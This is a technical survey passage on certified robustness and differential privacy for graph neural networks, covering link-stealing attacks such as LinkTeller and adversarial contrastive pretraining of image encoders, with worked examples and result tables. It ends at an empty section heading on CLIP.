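*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) randomly flips entries of the adjacency matrix, the table of ones and zeros that records which nodes share a link. Gaussian noise is unsuitable for links because it would join almost every pair of nodes by a link with a strength such as 0.4 or −0.3. After the flips, each noisy copy of the graph lacks some real links and contains some random new ones. The network classifies the nodes in every copy, and each node's final label is the one it receives most often.

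A single flip probability for all entries would ruin the graph, because real graphs have far more missing links than existing ones. In the citation network Cora-ML, flipping just 1% of the entries would give each paper about 28 random links, while the average paper has about six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore delete each existing link with probability $p_-$ and add each missing one with a much smaller probability $p_+$. In one test, they set $p_-$ to 0.4 and $p_+$ to 0.00002, which removes about 3,200 of Cora-ML's 7,981 links and adds about 80. They also train the network on noisy graphs so that it learns to work with deleted links.

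### Working out the bound

Suppose for simplicity that both flip probabilities are 0.2 and that the attacker adds one link. Only that entry of the matrix has changed, so the noise treats the rest of the graph exactly as before. The noisy copies fall into two groups:

| Noisy copies | Share, clean graph | Share, attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Without the link | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| With the link | 0.2 | 0.8 |

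Let the winning label have 95% of the votes on the clean graph. In the worst case for the defender, these votes include all the copies without the link, which become rarer after the attack. The remaining 0.15 comes from copies with the link, which become four times as common. The label's share after the attack is therefore at least

$$0.2+0.15\times4=0.8,$$

so the prediction stands. With a majority of only 85%, the same calculation gives $0.2+0.05\times4=0.4$, and the certificate fails. It also fails for a 95% majority if the attacker changes two links:

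| Links changed | Guaranteed share with a 95% majority | Majority needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | more than 87.5% |
| 2 | 35% | more than 96.9% |
| 3 | 32% | more than 99.2% |

Certification can fail even when no attack exists, because the calculation allows for every classifier that could have produced the same votes, including ones much more fragile than the real network.

More noise strengthens the guarantee for a given majority, but it also makes the graph harder to classify, which shrinks the majority. Calculating the guarantee is fast because an attack with $r$ changes divides the noisy copies into only $r+1$ groups. On an image task, an earlier method took four days to compute the same bounds that Bojchevski and colleagues computed in 2.5 milliseconds, not counting the time to classify the noisy copies.

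### Why added links are harder to certify

Suppose the noise only deletes links, each with probability 0.8, and a node's winning label again gets 95% of the votes on the clean graph. If the attacker adds a link, the noise removes it from 80% of the copies, which then look exactly like copies of the clean graph. The winning label therefore keeps at least $0.8\times0.95=76\%$ of the votes. The guaranteed share falls to 61% with two added links and to 49% with three, which is no longer a majority, so the certificate covers two additions.

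The same noise also certifies the prediction against up to ten deletions. If the attacker deletes $r$ links, the noise would have deleted all of them in a fraction $0.8^r$ of the clean copies. At worst, all the opposing votes come from these copies, and their share grows from 0.05 to $0.05/0.8^r$, which stays below one half up to $r=10$.

Bojchevski and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they certified a GCN against changes to node features, in this case the words in each paper's abstract. The table gives the average number of changes that the certificates covered:

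| $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Deleted words | Added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.7 | 2.1 |

Changes to links were harder to certify against than changes to words, and added links were the hardest. Most papers have so few links that a handful of fake ones can outweigh the real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three types of graph network they tested was really robust to changed links.

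They also pointed out that the stronger guarantee against deletions is useful when an attacker has already added fake links to a graph. Deleting those links would restore the clean graph, so a certificate against that many deletions proves that the prediction is the same as it would have been on the clean graph. But the certificate treats the trained network as fixed, so this argument fails if the fake links also influenced training.

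Graphs have one computational advantage over images, since a single noisy copy provides a vote for every node. Certifying all the test nodes in Cora-ML with a million copies took less than 25 minutes. But each certificate applies to only one graph, so the operator of a payment network would have to repeat the certification as new payments arrive.

Even a guarantee against one changed link is useful, because one change often misled an undefended GCN in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. But it offers little protection against a fraudster who can open ten accounts and link them all to the same target. Researchers still use the method to compare models. For example, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) uses it to compare the certified accuracy of two networks on Cora.

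### One graph for all the attacker's targets

An attacker who wants to mislead many nodes must use a single altered graph for all of them. Certificates computed for each node separately don't account for this. Suppose that 1,000 nodes form 100 groups of ten, that each prediction depends only on the node's own group, and that every prediction has a certificate against seven changes. If the attacker can make 80 changes, no particular prediction is guaranteed to stay the same, because the attacker could make all 80 in that node's group. But it takes at least eight changes to affect any prediction in a group, so the attacker can affect at most ten groups, and at least 900 predictions stay the same.

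Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, turned this argument into an optimisation problem. In a two-layer network, a prediction depends only on nodes within two links. Let $b_m$ be the number of changes at node $m$, let $\psi^{(n)}_m$ be 1 if node $m$ can influence the prediction for node $n$, and let $p_n$ be the smallest number of changes that the certificate for node $n$ does not cover. The number of predictions that are safe at the same time, out of $N$, is at least

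$$\min_{b,t}\; N-\sum_n t_n \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_m \psi^{(n)}_m b_m\ge p_n t_n \ \text{ for every } n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le r .$$

The variable $t_n$ is 1 if the attacker may have changed the prediction for node $n$, which requires at least $p_n$ changes within reach of that node. The last condition limits the attacker to $r$ changes in total. Solving the problem with whole-number variables took up to 94 hours on Cora, so Schuchardt and colleagues allowed fractional values. This can only make the guarantee more cautious, and it reduces the solving time for one type of change to between a fraction of a second and a few minutes.

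On the Citeseer citation network, the certificate covered an average of 352 deleted words, up from 7. Limiting what the attacker can do at each node helps further. On Cora-ML, with 1,000 deleted links in total, allowing at most one deletion per node more than doubled the share of certified nodes.

These large numbers mean something different from the single-node radii. The collective certificate guarantees how many predictions will survive, but the attacker can choose which ones fail, so it gives no extra assurance about a particular bank account. It also offers no improvement against added links, because a new link can bring any node within reach of any other. Schuchardt and colleagues consider added links less relevant in practice, while Bojchevski and colleagues say that attackers can often add links more easily than remove them. The second view is more convincing for fraud, because a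 fraudster can make new payments but cannot erase other people's.

### Poisoning and very wide networks

Poisoning is harder to certify because the attacker changes the training data and so the network itself. To rule out every attack directly, the defender would have to retrain the network on every possible version of the data. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, avoid this with a result about infinitely wide networks. Trained with a suitable loss, such a network gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier whose training has a simple mathematical description. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the output for node $t$ is

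$$f(t)=\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of training node $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training gives it, and $Q_{ti}$ measures how strongly training on node $i$ affects the output for node $t$.

Their method, QPCert, covers attackers who slightly alter the features of some nodes. Small alterations can move each $Q_{ti}$ only within a known range. A solver searches these ranges, and the weights that training would then produce, for a case in which the output changes sign. If none exists, the prediction is certified. Because the search treats each range separately, it includes combinations of values that no real attack could produce. The guarantees were close to the best possible for small alterations but looser for large ones.

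QPCert certified some predictions even when the attacker could alter every labelled node, and graph networks did better in that test than a network that ignored the links. But the solver needs two yes-or-no variables per labelled node, which limits the method to graphs with few labels. A two-class version of Cora-ML had 20 labelled nodes and 1,215 unlabelled ones. The largest test graph, a two-class version of the Wikipedia network WikiCS, had 4,640 unlabelled nodes.

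*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach to attackers who change training labels. A label has only two possible values, so the solver can represent the attack exactly, without QPCert's approximation. The paper also derives a collective version. The method handles at most 100 to 200 training labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) extends label certificates to image datasets, with some loss of accuracy, but does not study graphs.

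All three certificates are strictly valid only for infinitely wide networks. Gosch and colleagues show that, with high probability, the output of a network whose narrowest layer has $h$ units differs from that of an infinitely wide one by at most a constant times $\ln h/\sqrt h$. This factor is 0.52 for 64 units, a typical width for a GCN, and still 0.22 for 1,000. The certificates therefore guarantee little about the networks that people normally train on these graphs.

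### Dividing the training data

An older method, which Levine and Feizi published for images in 2021, works for networks of any width. It divides the training labels into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each part and takes a majority vote. Each changed label affects only one model, so it can narrow the winner's lead by at most two votes. If 60 of 80 models vote for one topic and 15 for the runner-up, changing up to 22 labels cannot change the prediction.

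Splitting the training data this way works for images, where each part can still contain many labelled examples. Splitting Cora-ML into 80 parts leaves each model about ten labels for seven topics. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, found that accuracy then fell to about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN. To recover accuracy, they had each model spread its few labels along the links to nearby nodes, then add its most confident predictions as further labels. A poisoned model's errors don't affect the other models, so the proof still holds. With this change, the vote typically reached 70 to 80% accuracy before any attack.

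To certify against changed links, the new method divides the links instead, typically into 800 parts. Each part of Cora-ML then has about ten links, and the model adds new ones between nodes that it confidently places in the same class. The baseline, again a network that ignores links, reached 74.0% on Cora-ML, less than five points below the GCN. An earlier certificate of this kind, PGNNCert, did worse than this baseline on every dataset in the comparison, while the new method did better than the baseline for limited numbers of changed links.

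The label version scales to ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers, but adding links takes too much computation on graphs of that size. Certifying against changed labels and changed links together is also still difficult. On the smaller graphs, the method could use only about ten parts and gave little protection against even one change.

The true robustness may be higher than the certificates show, because links chosen to mislead a single GCN hardly affected the vote of 800 models. However, nobody has yet designed an adaptive attack on such a vote.

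The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot edit node features, because these determine which part each label or link goes into. The added labels and links help only if neighbours tend to be alike. On artificial graphs, they began to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class. In Cora the figure is 81%, but it could be much lower in a payment network where fraudsters deal mainly with honest customers.

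## Private training when every record has neighbours

In a network of friendships, payments or patients, the links may be secret, and a graph neural network can reveal them to people who see only its predictions. Differential privacy can limit such leaks, but DP-SGD relies on each record affecting only one gradient. In a graph, a person's record also affects their neighbours' gradients.

### Stealing links from predictions

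*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can query a model about any node and receive the node's predicted probability of belonging to each class. In the paper's example, a social network uses another company's tool to detect fake accounts and sends that company some predictions for debugging.

The attack works because graph networks average each node's value with its neighbours' values. Suppose one person has the number 0.9 and a neighbour with 0.3, while another has −0.9 and a neighbour with −0.3. If the two people are not linked, their averages are 0.6 and −0.6. If they are linked, each person's number enters the other's average, and the results are 0.1 and −0.1. Since a link makes their outputs more similar, the attacker guesses that pairs with similar outputs are linked.

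He and colleagues tested this on three citation networks and five chemical datasets. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair looks more similar than a randomly chosen unlinked one, so guessing scores 0.5. Using only the outputs, the attack scored 0.959 on the Citeseer citation network but only 0.635 on ENZYMES, a chemical dataset. An attacker who already knew half of the links could train a classifier to find the rest, which raised the scores to 0.973 and 0.882. Part of the success on Citeseer comes from linked papers having similar features, since comparing those features alone scored 0.878.

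These figures make the attack look more useful than it would be on a whole graph, because the tests used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. In one such test on Citeseer, the attack found 99.1% of the links, and 78.8% of the links it predicted were real. If only one pair in 1,000 were linked, fewer than 1 in 250 predicted links would be real at the same error rates.

Wu, Long and colleagues (2021), in *LinkTeller*, tested a stronger attack at realistic densities. They had in mind an internet company in which one division holds the links between users and another holds the users' features. The first division trains the model and answers queries from the second, which wants to learn the links:

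1. The attacker sends the features of a group of people and records the predictions.
2. It multiplies one person's features by slightly more than 1 and sends the group again.
3. It measures how far everybody else's prediction has moved.
4. After doing this for each person, it ranks all pairs by this influence and accepts as many as it believes are linked.

In the example above, changing −0.9 to −0.99 moves the other person's average from 0.1 to 0.07 if the two are linked, and leaves it at 0.6 if they are not. In a network with one layer, any change in the average therefore proves a link. With two layers, the averages of friends of friends also change, but usually by less.

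The table shows results for 500 randomly chosen nodes when the attacker knew roughly how many links to expect. Precision is the share of guesses that were right, and recall is the share of actual links the attacker found. The Twitch graphs link users who are friends on the streaming service, and the PPI graph links proteins.

| Graph | LinkTeller: precision | LinkTeller: recall | Comparing outputs: precision |
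|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, Russia | 71.8% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Twitch, France | 84.1% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| PPI | 89.5% | 91.9% | 0.3% |

An attacker who assumed the Russian graph had only a quarter of its true number of links found fewer of them (26.0%), but 95.1% of the guesses were right. The operator might notice hundreds of nearly identical queries, though Wu and colleagues point out that such detection offers no guarantee.

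Comparing outputs failed here because the model was trained on one graph and queried about another. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the outputs of models built to work on new graphs can still reveal links in the training graph, even to an attacker who knows nothing about its structure. *LinkThief* (Zhang, 2024) combines outputs with structural patterns from a partly leaked graph to target linked nodes whose outputs are not similar.

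### What edge-level and node-level privacy promise

Differential privacy for graphs has two main forms, which differ in the privacy unit. *GAP* (Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2022) defines them by which graphs count as adjacent. Two graphs are adjacent under edge-level privacy if they differ by a single link, and under node-level privacy if one has an extra node, along with that node's features, label and links.

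Edge-level privacy guarantees that the model would be almost the same without any one of a person's friendships. It does not protect their profile, and it protects their full list of friends much less well than a single friendship. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for each link, it rises to 6 for all the links of someone with 60 friends. Node-level privacy guarantees that the model would be almost the same without any of a person's data, much like user-level privacy on phones.

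*Preserving Node-level Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2023) uses Twitter to illustrate two possible meanings of "played no part". If someone deletes their account, it also disappears from other people's lists of accounts they follow. If someone only declines to take part in the training, those lists stay the same. Xiang and colleagues protect the second choice. They consider protecting the first too ambitious, and hiding whether somebody uses a very popular network may have little value.

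For edge-level privacy, Wu and colleagues derived a limit on link stealing. If a share $k$ of all pairs are linked, the precision of any attack is at most

$$e^{\varepsilon}\,k .$$

When 1% of node pairs are linked, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.69 limits an attacker's precision to at most 2%. At an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.6, the limit reaches 100% and so no longer constrains the attacker. In experiments, private models did not always resist the LinkTeller attack when $\varepsilon$ was above 5.

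The simplest way to get edge-level privacy is to randomise the table of links before training, but this needs a lot of noise. EdgeRand, for example, links more than a quarter of all pairs of nodes when $\varepsilon$ is 1. On a graph the size of Cora, that would mean nearly a million false links, compared with 5,429 real ones. Wu and colleagues' alternative, LapGraph, adds noise to every entry in the table and keeps only the largest, roughly as many as there were real links.

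Researchers disagree about whether edge-level privacy is enough. *Privacy-preserving design of graph neural networks with applications to vertical federated learning* (2023) argues that it might be, because models with edge-level privacy also withstood membership inference against whole nodes. Sajadmanesh and colleagues accept it only where the features and labels are public or not sensitive, so a social network with private profiles needs node-level privacy. Their position is safer, because withstanding one kind of attack guarantees little, as the adaptive attacks on graph defences showed.

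### Why clipping each gradient is not enough

Clipping each gradient to a length of $C$ limits a record's influence to $C$ only if the record affects no other gradient. Removing a person from a graph deletes one gradient and alters many others. (Contrastive losses couple examples in a similar way.)

Daigavane, Madan and colleagues (2021), in *Node-Level Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks*, count how many. Suppose that at most 10 nodes read any one node's data directly, and that the network has two layers. A person's data then enter

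- 1 gradient through their own node,
- up to 10 through the nodes that read theirs, and
- up to 100 through the nodes that read those.

That makes 111 gradients. For a cap of $K$ and $r$ layers, the number is

$$N(K,r)=1+K+K^2+\dots+K^r .$$

Each altered gradient could reverse direction, a change of up to $2C$, so the sensitivity is below $2C\times111=222C$, compared with $C$ for independent records. Without a cap, the sensitivity could be much higher, because an account whose data reach 5,000 others affects 5,001 gradients in a single layer.

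The usual privacy benefit of random sampling also needs a new proof, because a person outside the batch may still influence it through a neighbour in the batch.

### Capping the neighbours

Daigavane and colleagues keep DP-SGD but control how often each node appears:

1. For each node, the algorithm lists the training nodes that would read its data. It keeps each entry at random, so that on average $K/2$ remain. If more than $K$ are left, it removes the node from everybody's neighbourhood.
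2. It builds a small subgraph around each training node by following the remaining links for $r$ steps.
3. In each training step it draws a random batch of subgraphs, computes one gradient per subgraph and clips it to $C$.
4. It adds the gradients together with Gaussian noise in proportion to $2C\,N(K,r)$, and updates the weights.

The cap has to limit how many nodes use a person's data. Many graph networks already limit how many neighbours each node uses, to save computation, but a node with many connections can still be in thousands of neighbourhoods.

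A new theorem recovers part of the benefit of sampling by averaging the privacy loss over the possible numbers of affected subgraphs in a batch. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network with 90,941 training papers, a batch of 10,000 would contain only about 12 of the 111 affected subgraphs on average.

As with edge attacks, the baseline is a model that ignores the links. The table gives the accuracy of one-layer networks at an $\varepsilon$ of at most 12.

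| Dataset | With links, not private | With links, private | Without links, not private | Without links, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | 67.8% | 61.8% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| ogbn-products | 76.0% | 67.3% | 61.4% | 56.4% |
| ogbn-mag | 34.1% | 28.9% | 27.0% | 25.1% |
| Reddit | 94.1% | 92.4% | 72.4% | 69.5% |

On all four datasets, the private graph model outperformed a model that ignored the links and had no privacy noise. The advantage can be small, though. When Daigavane and colleagues cut all the links between the training and test papers of ogbn-arxiv and allowed an $\varepsilon$ of 15, the private graph model reached 56.1%, against 55.5% for the unprotected model without links. A second layer helped only on Reddit. The privacy guarantees are also weak, since an $\varepsilon$ of 12 allows even odds to shift to about 163,000 to 1.

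Accuracy on ogbn-arxiv varied little with the cap on neighbours, staying between 60.5% and 62.9% for caps from 3 to 30. A higher cap gives each node more neighbours to learn from but requires more noise, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

### Noise on the neighbour sums

GAP, the method by Sajadmanesh and colleagues, adds noise where the model reads the graph and then never reads it again.

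1. An encoder learns to compress each node's features into a short vector, 16 numbers in the tests, without using any links. The algorithm scales every vector to length 1.
2. For each node $v$, it adds up the vectors of the neighbours and then adds noise:
$$\tilde x_v=\sum_{u\in N(v)}x_u+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$
3. It scales the results back to length 1 and repeats step 2, up to five times in all, so that information travels further.
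4. It stores all the noisy sums and trains an ordinary classifier on them.

Computing the sums once greatly reduces privacy loss. GAP has to protect only two readings of the graph, whereas a model that reads the graph twice in each of 100 training steps would have to protect 200. GAP uses sums because an average also depends on the number of neighbours, which is private.

Removing one link takes one vector of length 1 out of one sum, so the edge-level sensitivity is 1. Removing a person who has $D$ neighbours changes $D$ different sums, each by a vector of length 1. Because these changes fall in separate rows of the output, their lengths combine as in Pythagoras' theorem:

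$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+\dots+1^2}=\sqrt D .$$

For the same $\varepsilon$, node-level privacy therefore requires $\sqrt D$ times as much noise in GAP's sums as edge-level privacy, where $D$ is the cap on neighbours. That is 10 times with a cap of 100 and 20 times with a cap of 400. GAP's noise also grows with the square root of the number of rounds. In degree-capped training, the altered gradients all go into one sum and can point the same way, so the noise for a single layer grows roughly in proportion to the cap.

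For node-level privacy, GAP must also train the encoder and the classifier with DP-SGD, which works normally because neither uses the links. The table compares GAP with models that ignore the links. The edge-level baseline needs no noise because it never uses the links and so cannot reveal them.

| Dataset | GAP, not private | GAP, edge-level, $\varepsilon=4$ | No links | GAP, node-level, $\varepsilon=8$ | No links, private, $\varepsilon=8$ |
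|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 80.0% | 76.3% | 50.8% | 63.2% | 50.2% |
| Reddit | 99.4% | 98.7% | 82.4% | 94.0% | 81.5% |
| Amazon | 91.2% | 83.8% | 71.1% | 77.4% | 73.6% |

The links helped least on Amazon, where products typically have 22 links, compared with 209 for Reddit posts. The noise added to a sum is the same size however many neighbours are included, so it can distort a sum of five vectors much more than a sum of 200. People with few connections therefore gain least from the graph. Raising the cap on neighbours kept improving accuracy on Reddit, but on the other two datasets the harm from extra noise eventually outweighed the benefit of extra neighbours.

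### Predictions that read the graph again

Protecting only the training can leave graph data exposed at prediction time. An image classifier trained with DP-SGD needs only its weights and the new image to make a prediction, but a graph network usually looks up the node's neighbours again each time. LinkTeller exploits this lookup, and would work even if the weights contained no private information.

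Daigavane and colleagues do not protect the prediction step. They assume that whoever makes the predictions may read the test graph freely, as when one company trains a model on its own users and another applies it to a separate network. This assumption is reasonable if the second company keeps the predictions to itself, but it fails when a social network trains on its users' links and then shows outsiders predictions about the same users.

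Adding noise at prediction time can reduce accuracy by more than the links improve it. When Sajadmanesh and colleagues patched Daigavane's method in this way, it reached 37.2% on Facebook at an $\varepsilon$ of 8, well below the 50.2% of the private model without links. They blame the patch and the method's restriction to one layer. This explains why the method performs worse in their paper than in Daigavane's.

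GAP avoids the problem by predicting from the stored noisy sums. Anything computed from a differentially private result stays private, however many queries are made. But the stored sums describe a fixed graph, and Sajadmanesh and colleagues leave graphs that change over time to future work. A prediction about a person also uses that person's own features without noise, so GAP hides only the person's neighbours.

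Xiang and colleagues use a simpler method. At prediction time, a test node receives information only from other test nodes, not from the training nodes whose data the method protects. This needs no noise, but predictions can't use the links between test and training nodes, and the links among test nodes are unprotected.

### Doubts about the cap and newer sampling

Xiang and colleagues also claim that the privacy analysis of a method from USENIX Security 2023 is fundamentally flawed. Their description fits GAP with node-level privacy. They argue that private embeddings of individual nodes cannot provide both strong node-level privacy and acceptable accuracy.

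One of their concerns is that capping the neighbours itself depends on private data. Suppose the cap is 100 and a node already has 100 neighbours. If another neighbour joins, the algorithm may drop an existing one to make room. The node's sum then loses one vector and gains another, so it can change by 2 instead of 1, and noise designed for a change of 1 is too small. GAP's node-level figures are therefore less certain than its edge-level ones, which need no cap.

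Xiang and colleagues' own method, HeterPoisson, picks the central nodes of its subgraphs at random. Instead of using a hard cap, it adds each neighbour with a probability of $M$ divided by the number of nodes that the neighbour's data can reach. If $M$ is 2, an account that reaches 1,000 others has a 0.2% chance of joining each one's subgraph, and an account that reaches 10 has a 20% chance. Both would appear twice on average if every node were central. When a node is central in one subgraph, the method blanks out its features in all the others so that its influence does not accumulate across subgraphs. Xiang and colleagues report large gains in accuracy over earlier methods, especially at small $\varepsilon$.

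Popular accounts can still appear more often than average by chance, so the privacy proof treats the sensitivity as a random variable. The proof also assumes that the number of links in the whole graph is fixed, which suits a guarantee for people who decline to take part but not for people who delete their accounts.

More recently, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed giving nodes different levels of protection in *Differentially Private Graph Neural Network With Importance-Grained Noise Adaption*. They argue that nodes of different importance have different privacy needs, and that existing methods lose accuracy by overprotecting some of them. If the noise varies between nodes, however, a single $\varepsilon$ no longer describes the protection each person gets.

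### Auditing the guarantees

Errors in proofs are one reason to test private graph models with real attacks. When Sajadmanesh and colleagues ran membership inference against GAP on the Facebook dataset, the attack's AUC was 0.817 without privacy and 0.527, close to guessing, at an $\varepsilon$ of 16. Even a very loose guarantee stopped this attack, but the test gives little evidence about whether the stated $\varepsilon$ is correct.

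*Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives another reason not to treat every successful attack on individual nodes as evidence of a broken differential privacy guarantee. Researchers often create a training graph by sampling nodes and keeping only the links among them. The training nodes lose their links to unsampled nodes, so they may differ from the test nodes before training begins. An attacker can exploit this difference, which differential privacy does not limit.

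A proper audit compares runs on two adjacent graphs. The auditor plants an unusual node, called a canary, runs the algorithm many times with and without it, and looks for a measurement that distinguishes the two cases. Suppose a test based on that measurement flags 80% of the runs with the canary and 10% of the runs without it. If the algorithm satisfied a claim of $\varepsilon=1$ with negligible $\delta$, the test could flag at most $e\times10\%$, or about 27%, of the runs with the canary, so the claim would be false. Passing an audit does not prove the claim true, because a better canary might still expose a fault. Xiang and colleagues audited HeterPoisson and found no violation.

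*Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) extends such audits to methods that publish a privatised version of a whole graph. It applies them to the released code of PrivDPR, a recent method with a node-level guarantee. The auditor must choose which node to plant and where in the output to look for its effect. Both choices are harder with graphs because one planted node can alter the structure of the entire published graph.

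## Adversarial training without labels

Adversarial training carried over to graphs because the model still had labels that an attack could make it mispredict. A self-supervised encoder is trained without labels, but it is just as vulnerable to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested seven such encoders, which classified 91 to 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly once a classifier was added on top. One PGD attack reduced the accuracy of all seven to 0.03% or less, and a supervised encoder did no better.

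The damage can spread because many developers build on the same public encoders. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes attackers who use a public encoder to prepare images that mislead the systems built on it, without knowing what those systems do.

### An attack that needs no class

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, replaced the true label in the attack with the identity of the picture. Instead of pushing an image towards the wrong class, the attack tries to break the match between two views of the same picture. Their method, robust contrastive learning (RoCL), works as follows:

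1. It makes two random views of an image, $v$ and $v'$.
2. It runs PGD on the pixels of $v$ to raise the contrastive loss $\ell$:
$$v_{i+1}=\Pi\big(v_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{v_i}\,\ell(v_i,\,v',\,\text{negatives})\big).$$
3. It trains the encoder to place the attacked view close to both clean ones.

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ keeps the change within the permitted range. Apart from the missing label, the objective has the same form as before:

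$$\min_\theta\sum_x\ \max_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell_\theta(v+r,\,v',\,\text{negatives}).$$

Suppose embeddings are directions on a dial, with the view $v$ at 0°, its partner $v'$ at 10°, and a view of another picture at 60°. With $\tau=0.5$, the contrastive loss is 0.32. If a small change to the pixels turns $v$ to 40°, $v$ is closer to the other picture than to its partner, and the loss rises to 0.77. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the same pixel change turns $v$ less.

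### Strong augmentation against robustness

Later methods kept this idea but changed the training. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced ACL, which trains on pairs of clean views and pairs of attacked views at the same time. The clean and attacked streams share weights but have separate batch normalisation, and the developer keeps the attacked stream as the encoder.

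*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) argued that encoders easily lose their robustness when the task changes from distinguishing individual images to distinguishing classes. Its method, AdvCL, clusters the images with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and uses the clusters as approximate classes. It also adds a third view of each image that contains only fine detail.

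All three methods had a problem with data augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring that creates the views. Contrastive learning needs strong augmentation, but Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, found that strong augmentation harms robustness in two ways. First, it makes the training images less like the test images. The statistical distance between them is about six times as large as with the mild augmentation used in supervised adversarial training. Second, it can make images from different classes identical, so that no encoder can separate them, for example when crops from pictures of a bird and a cat are both completely black.

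Halving the augmentation strength raised ACL's accuracy under attack from 37.6% to 41.8%, still below the 46.2% of supervised adversarial training.

DeACL, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, avoids the conflict by splitting the work into two stages. The first trains an ordinary encoder $f_0$ with strong augmentation and no attacks. The second trains a new encoder $f$ with mild augmentation, using the embeddings from $f_0$ in place of labels:

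$$L=d\big(f(x),f_0(x)\big)+2\,d\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),f(x)\big).$$

The distance $d$ is based on the angle between two embeddings. The first term preserves what $f_0$ has learned, and the second pulls the attacked image's embedding back towards that of the clean image. Using strong augmentation on the attacked images in the second stage reduced accuracy under attack from 45.3% to 7.6%.

Splitting the work also saves time. If learning without labels takes 10 times as many passes through the data, and attacks make each pass take 7 times as long, doing both together takes 70 times as long as ordinary training, while doing one after the other takes about 17 times as long. Zhang and colleagues report that their method trains in 0.45 days on one GPU, compared with 2.65 days for ACL and the equivalent of 12.6 days for AdvCL.

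Luo's method, DynACL, keeps a single stage but weakens the augmentation as training proceeds. With $T$ passes in total and a reduction every $K$ passes, the strength in pass $t$ is

$$s(t)=1-\left\lfloor\frac tK\right\rfloor\frac KT .$$

With 1,000 passes and $K=50$, the augmentation strength falls by 0.05 every 50 passes. At full strength, a crop may keep only a tenth of the picture, while at zero the method only mirrors images. The loss on attacked views starts with the same weight as the loss on clean views and ends with more than four times as much. After this training, an extended version called DynACL++ clusters the embeddings and briefly runs ordinary adversarial training with the clusters as labels.

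### The CIFAR-10 scores and what they left open

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-18. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, may change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps (written 8/255). In the middle columns, developers froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on labelled clean images. In the last column, they used labels to train the whole model adversarially. The DeACL figures come from its own paper and the others from Luo and colleagues.

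| Pretraining | Frozen, no attack | Frozen, attacked | Fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.4% | 46.2% | 49.0% |
| RoCL | 77.9% | 26.1% | 45.0% |
| ACL | 79.3% | 37.6% | 49.5% |
| AdvCL | 80.9% | 42.6% | 50.0% |
| DeACL | 80.2% | 45.3% | 50.4% |
| DynACL | 77.4% | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| DynACL++ | 79.8% | 46.5% | 50.3% |

Kim's group reported that RoCL was about as robust as supervised methods, but testing with weaker attacks had overstated its robustness. In the DeACL team's tests, RoCL kept 39.5% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack and 23.4% against AutoAttack. AdvCL's lead over ACL depended on its ImageNet encoder. When Luo's team replaced that encoder with one trained only on CIFAR-10, AdvCL fell to 37.5%.

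DynACL++ slightly beat supervised training under attack, but was less accurate on clean images. Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the best and worst label-free methods from about 20 points to under 6, so the choice of method matters most to developers who freeze the encoder. Label-free training is most useful when labels are scarce. With labels for only 1% of CIFAR-10, DynACL++ still reached 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

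These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes supervised work with larger networks and synthetic images, in which robust accuracy rises with scale and levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. Some researchers still work on small label-free encoders. For example, *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) adds adversarial training to a method that compares many crops of each image. But much recent work starts from large encoders that others have already trained.

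### Repairing CLIP's image encoder

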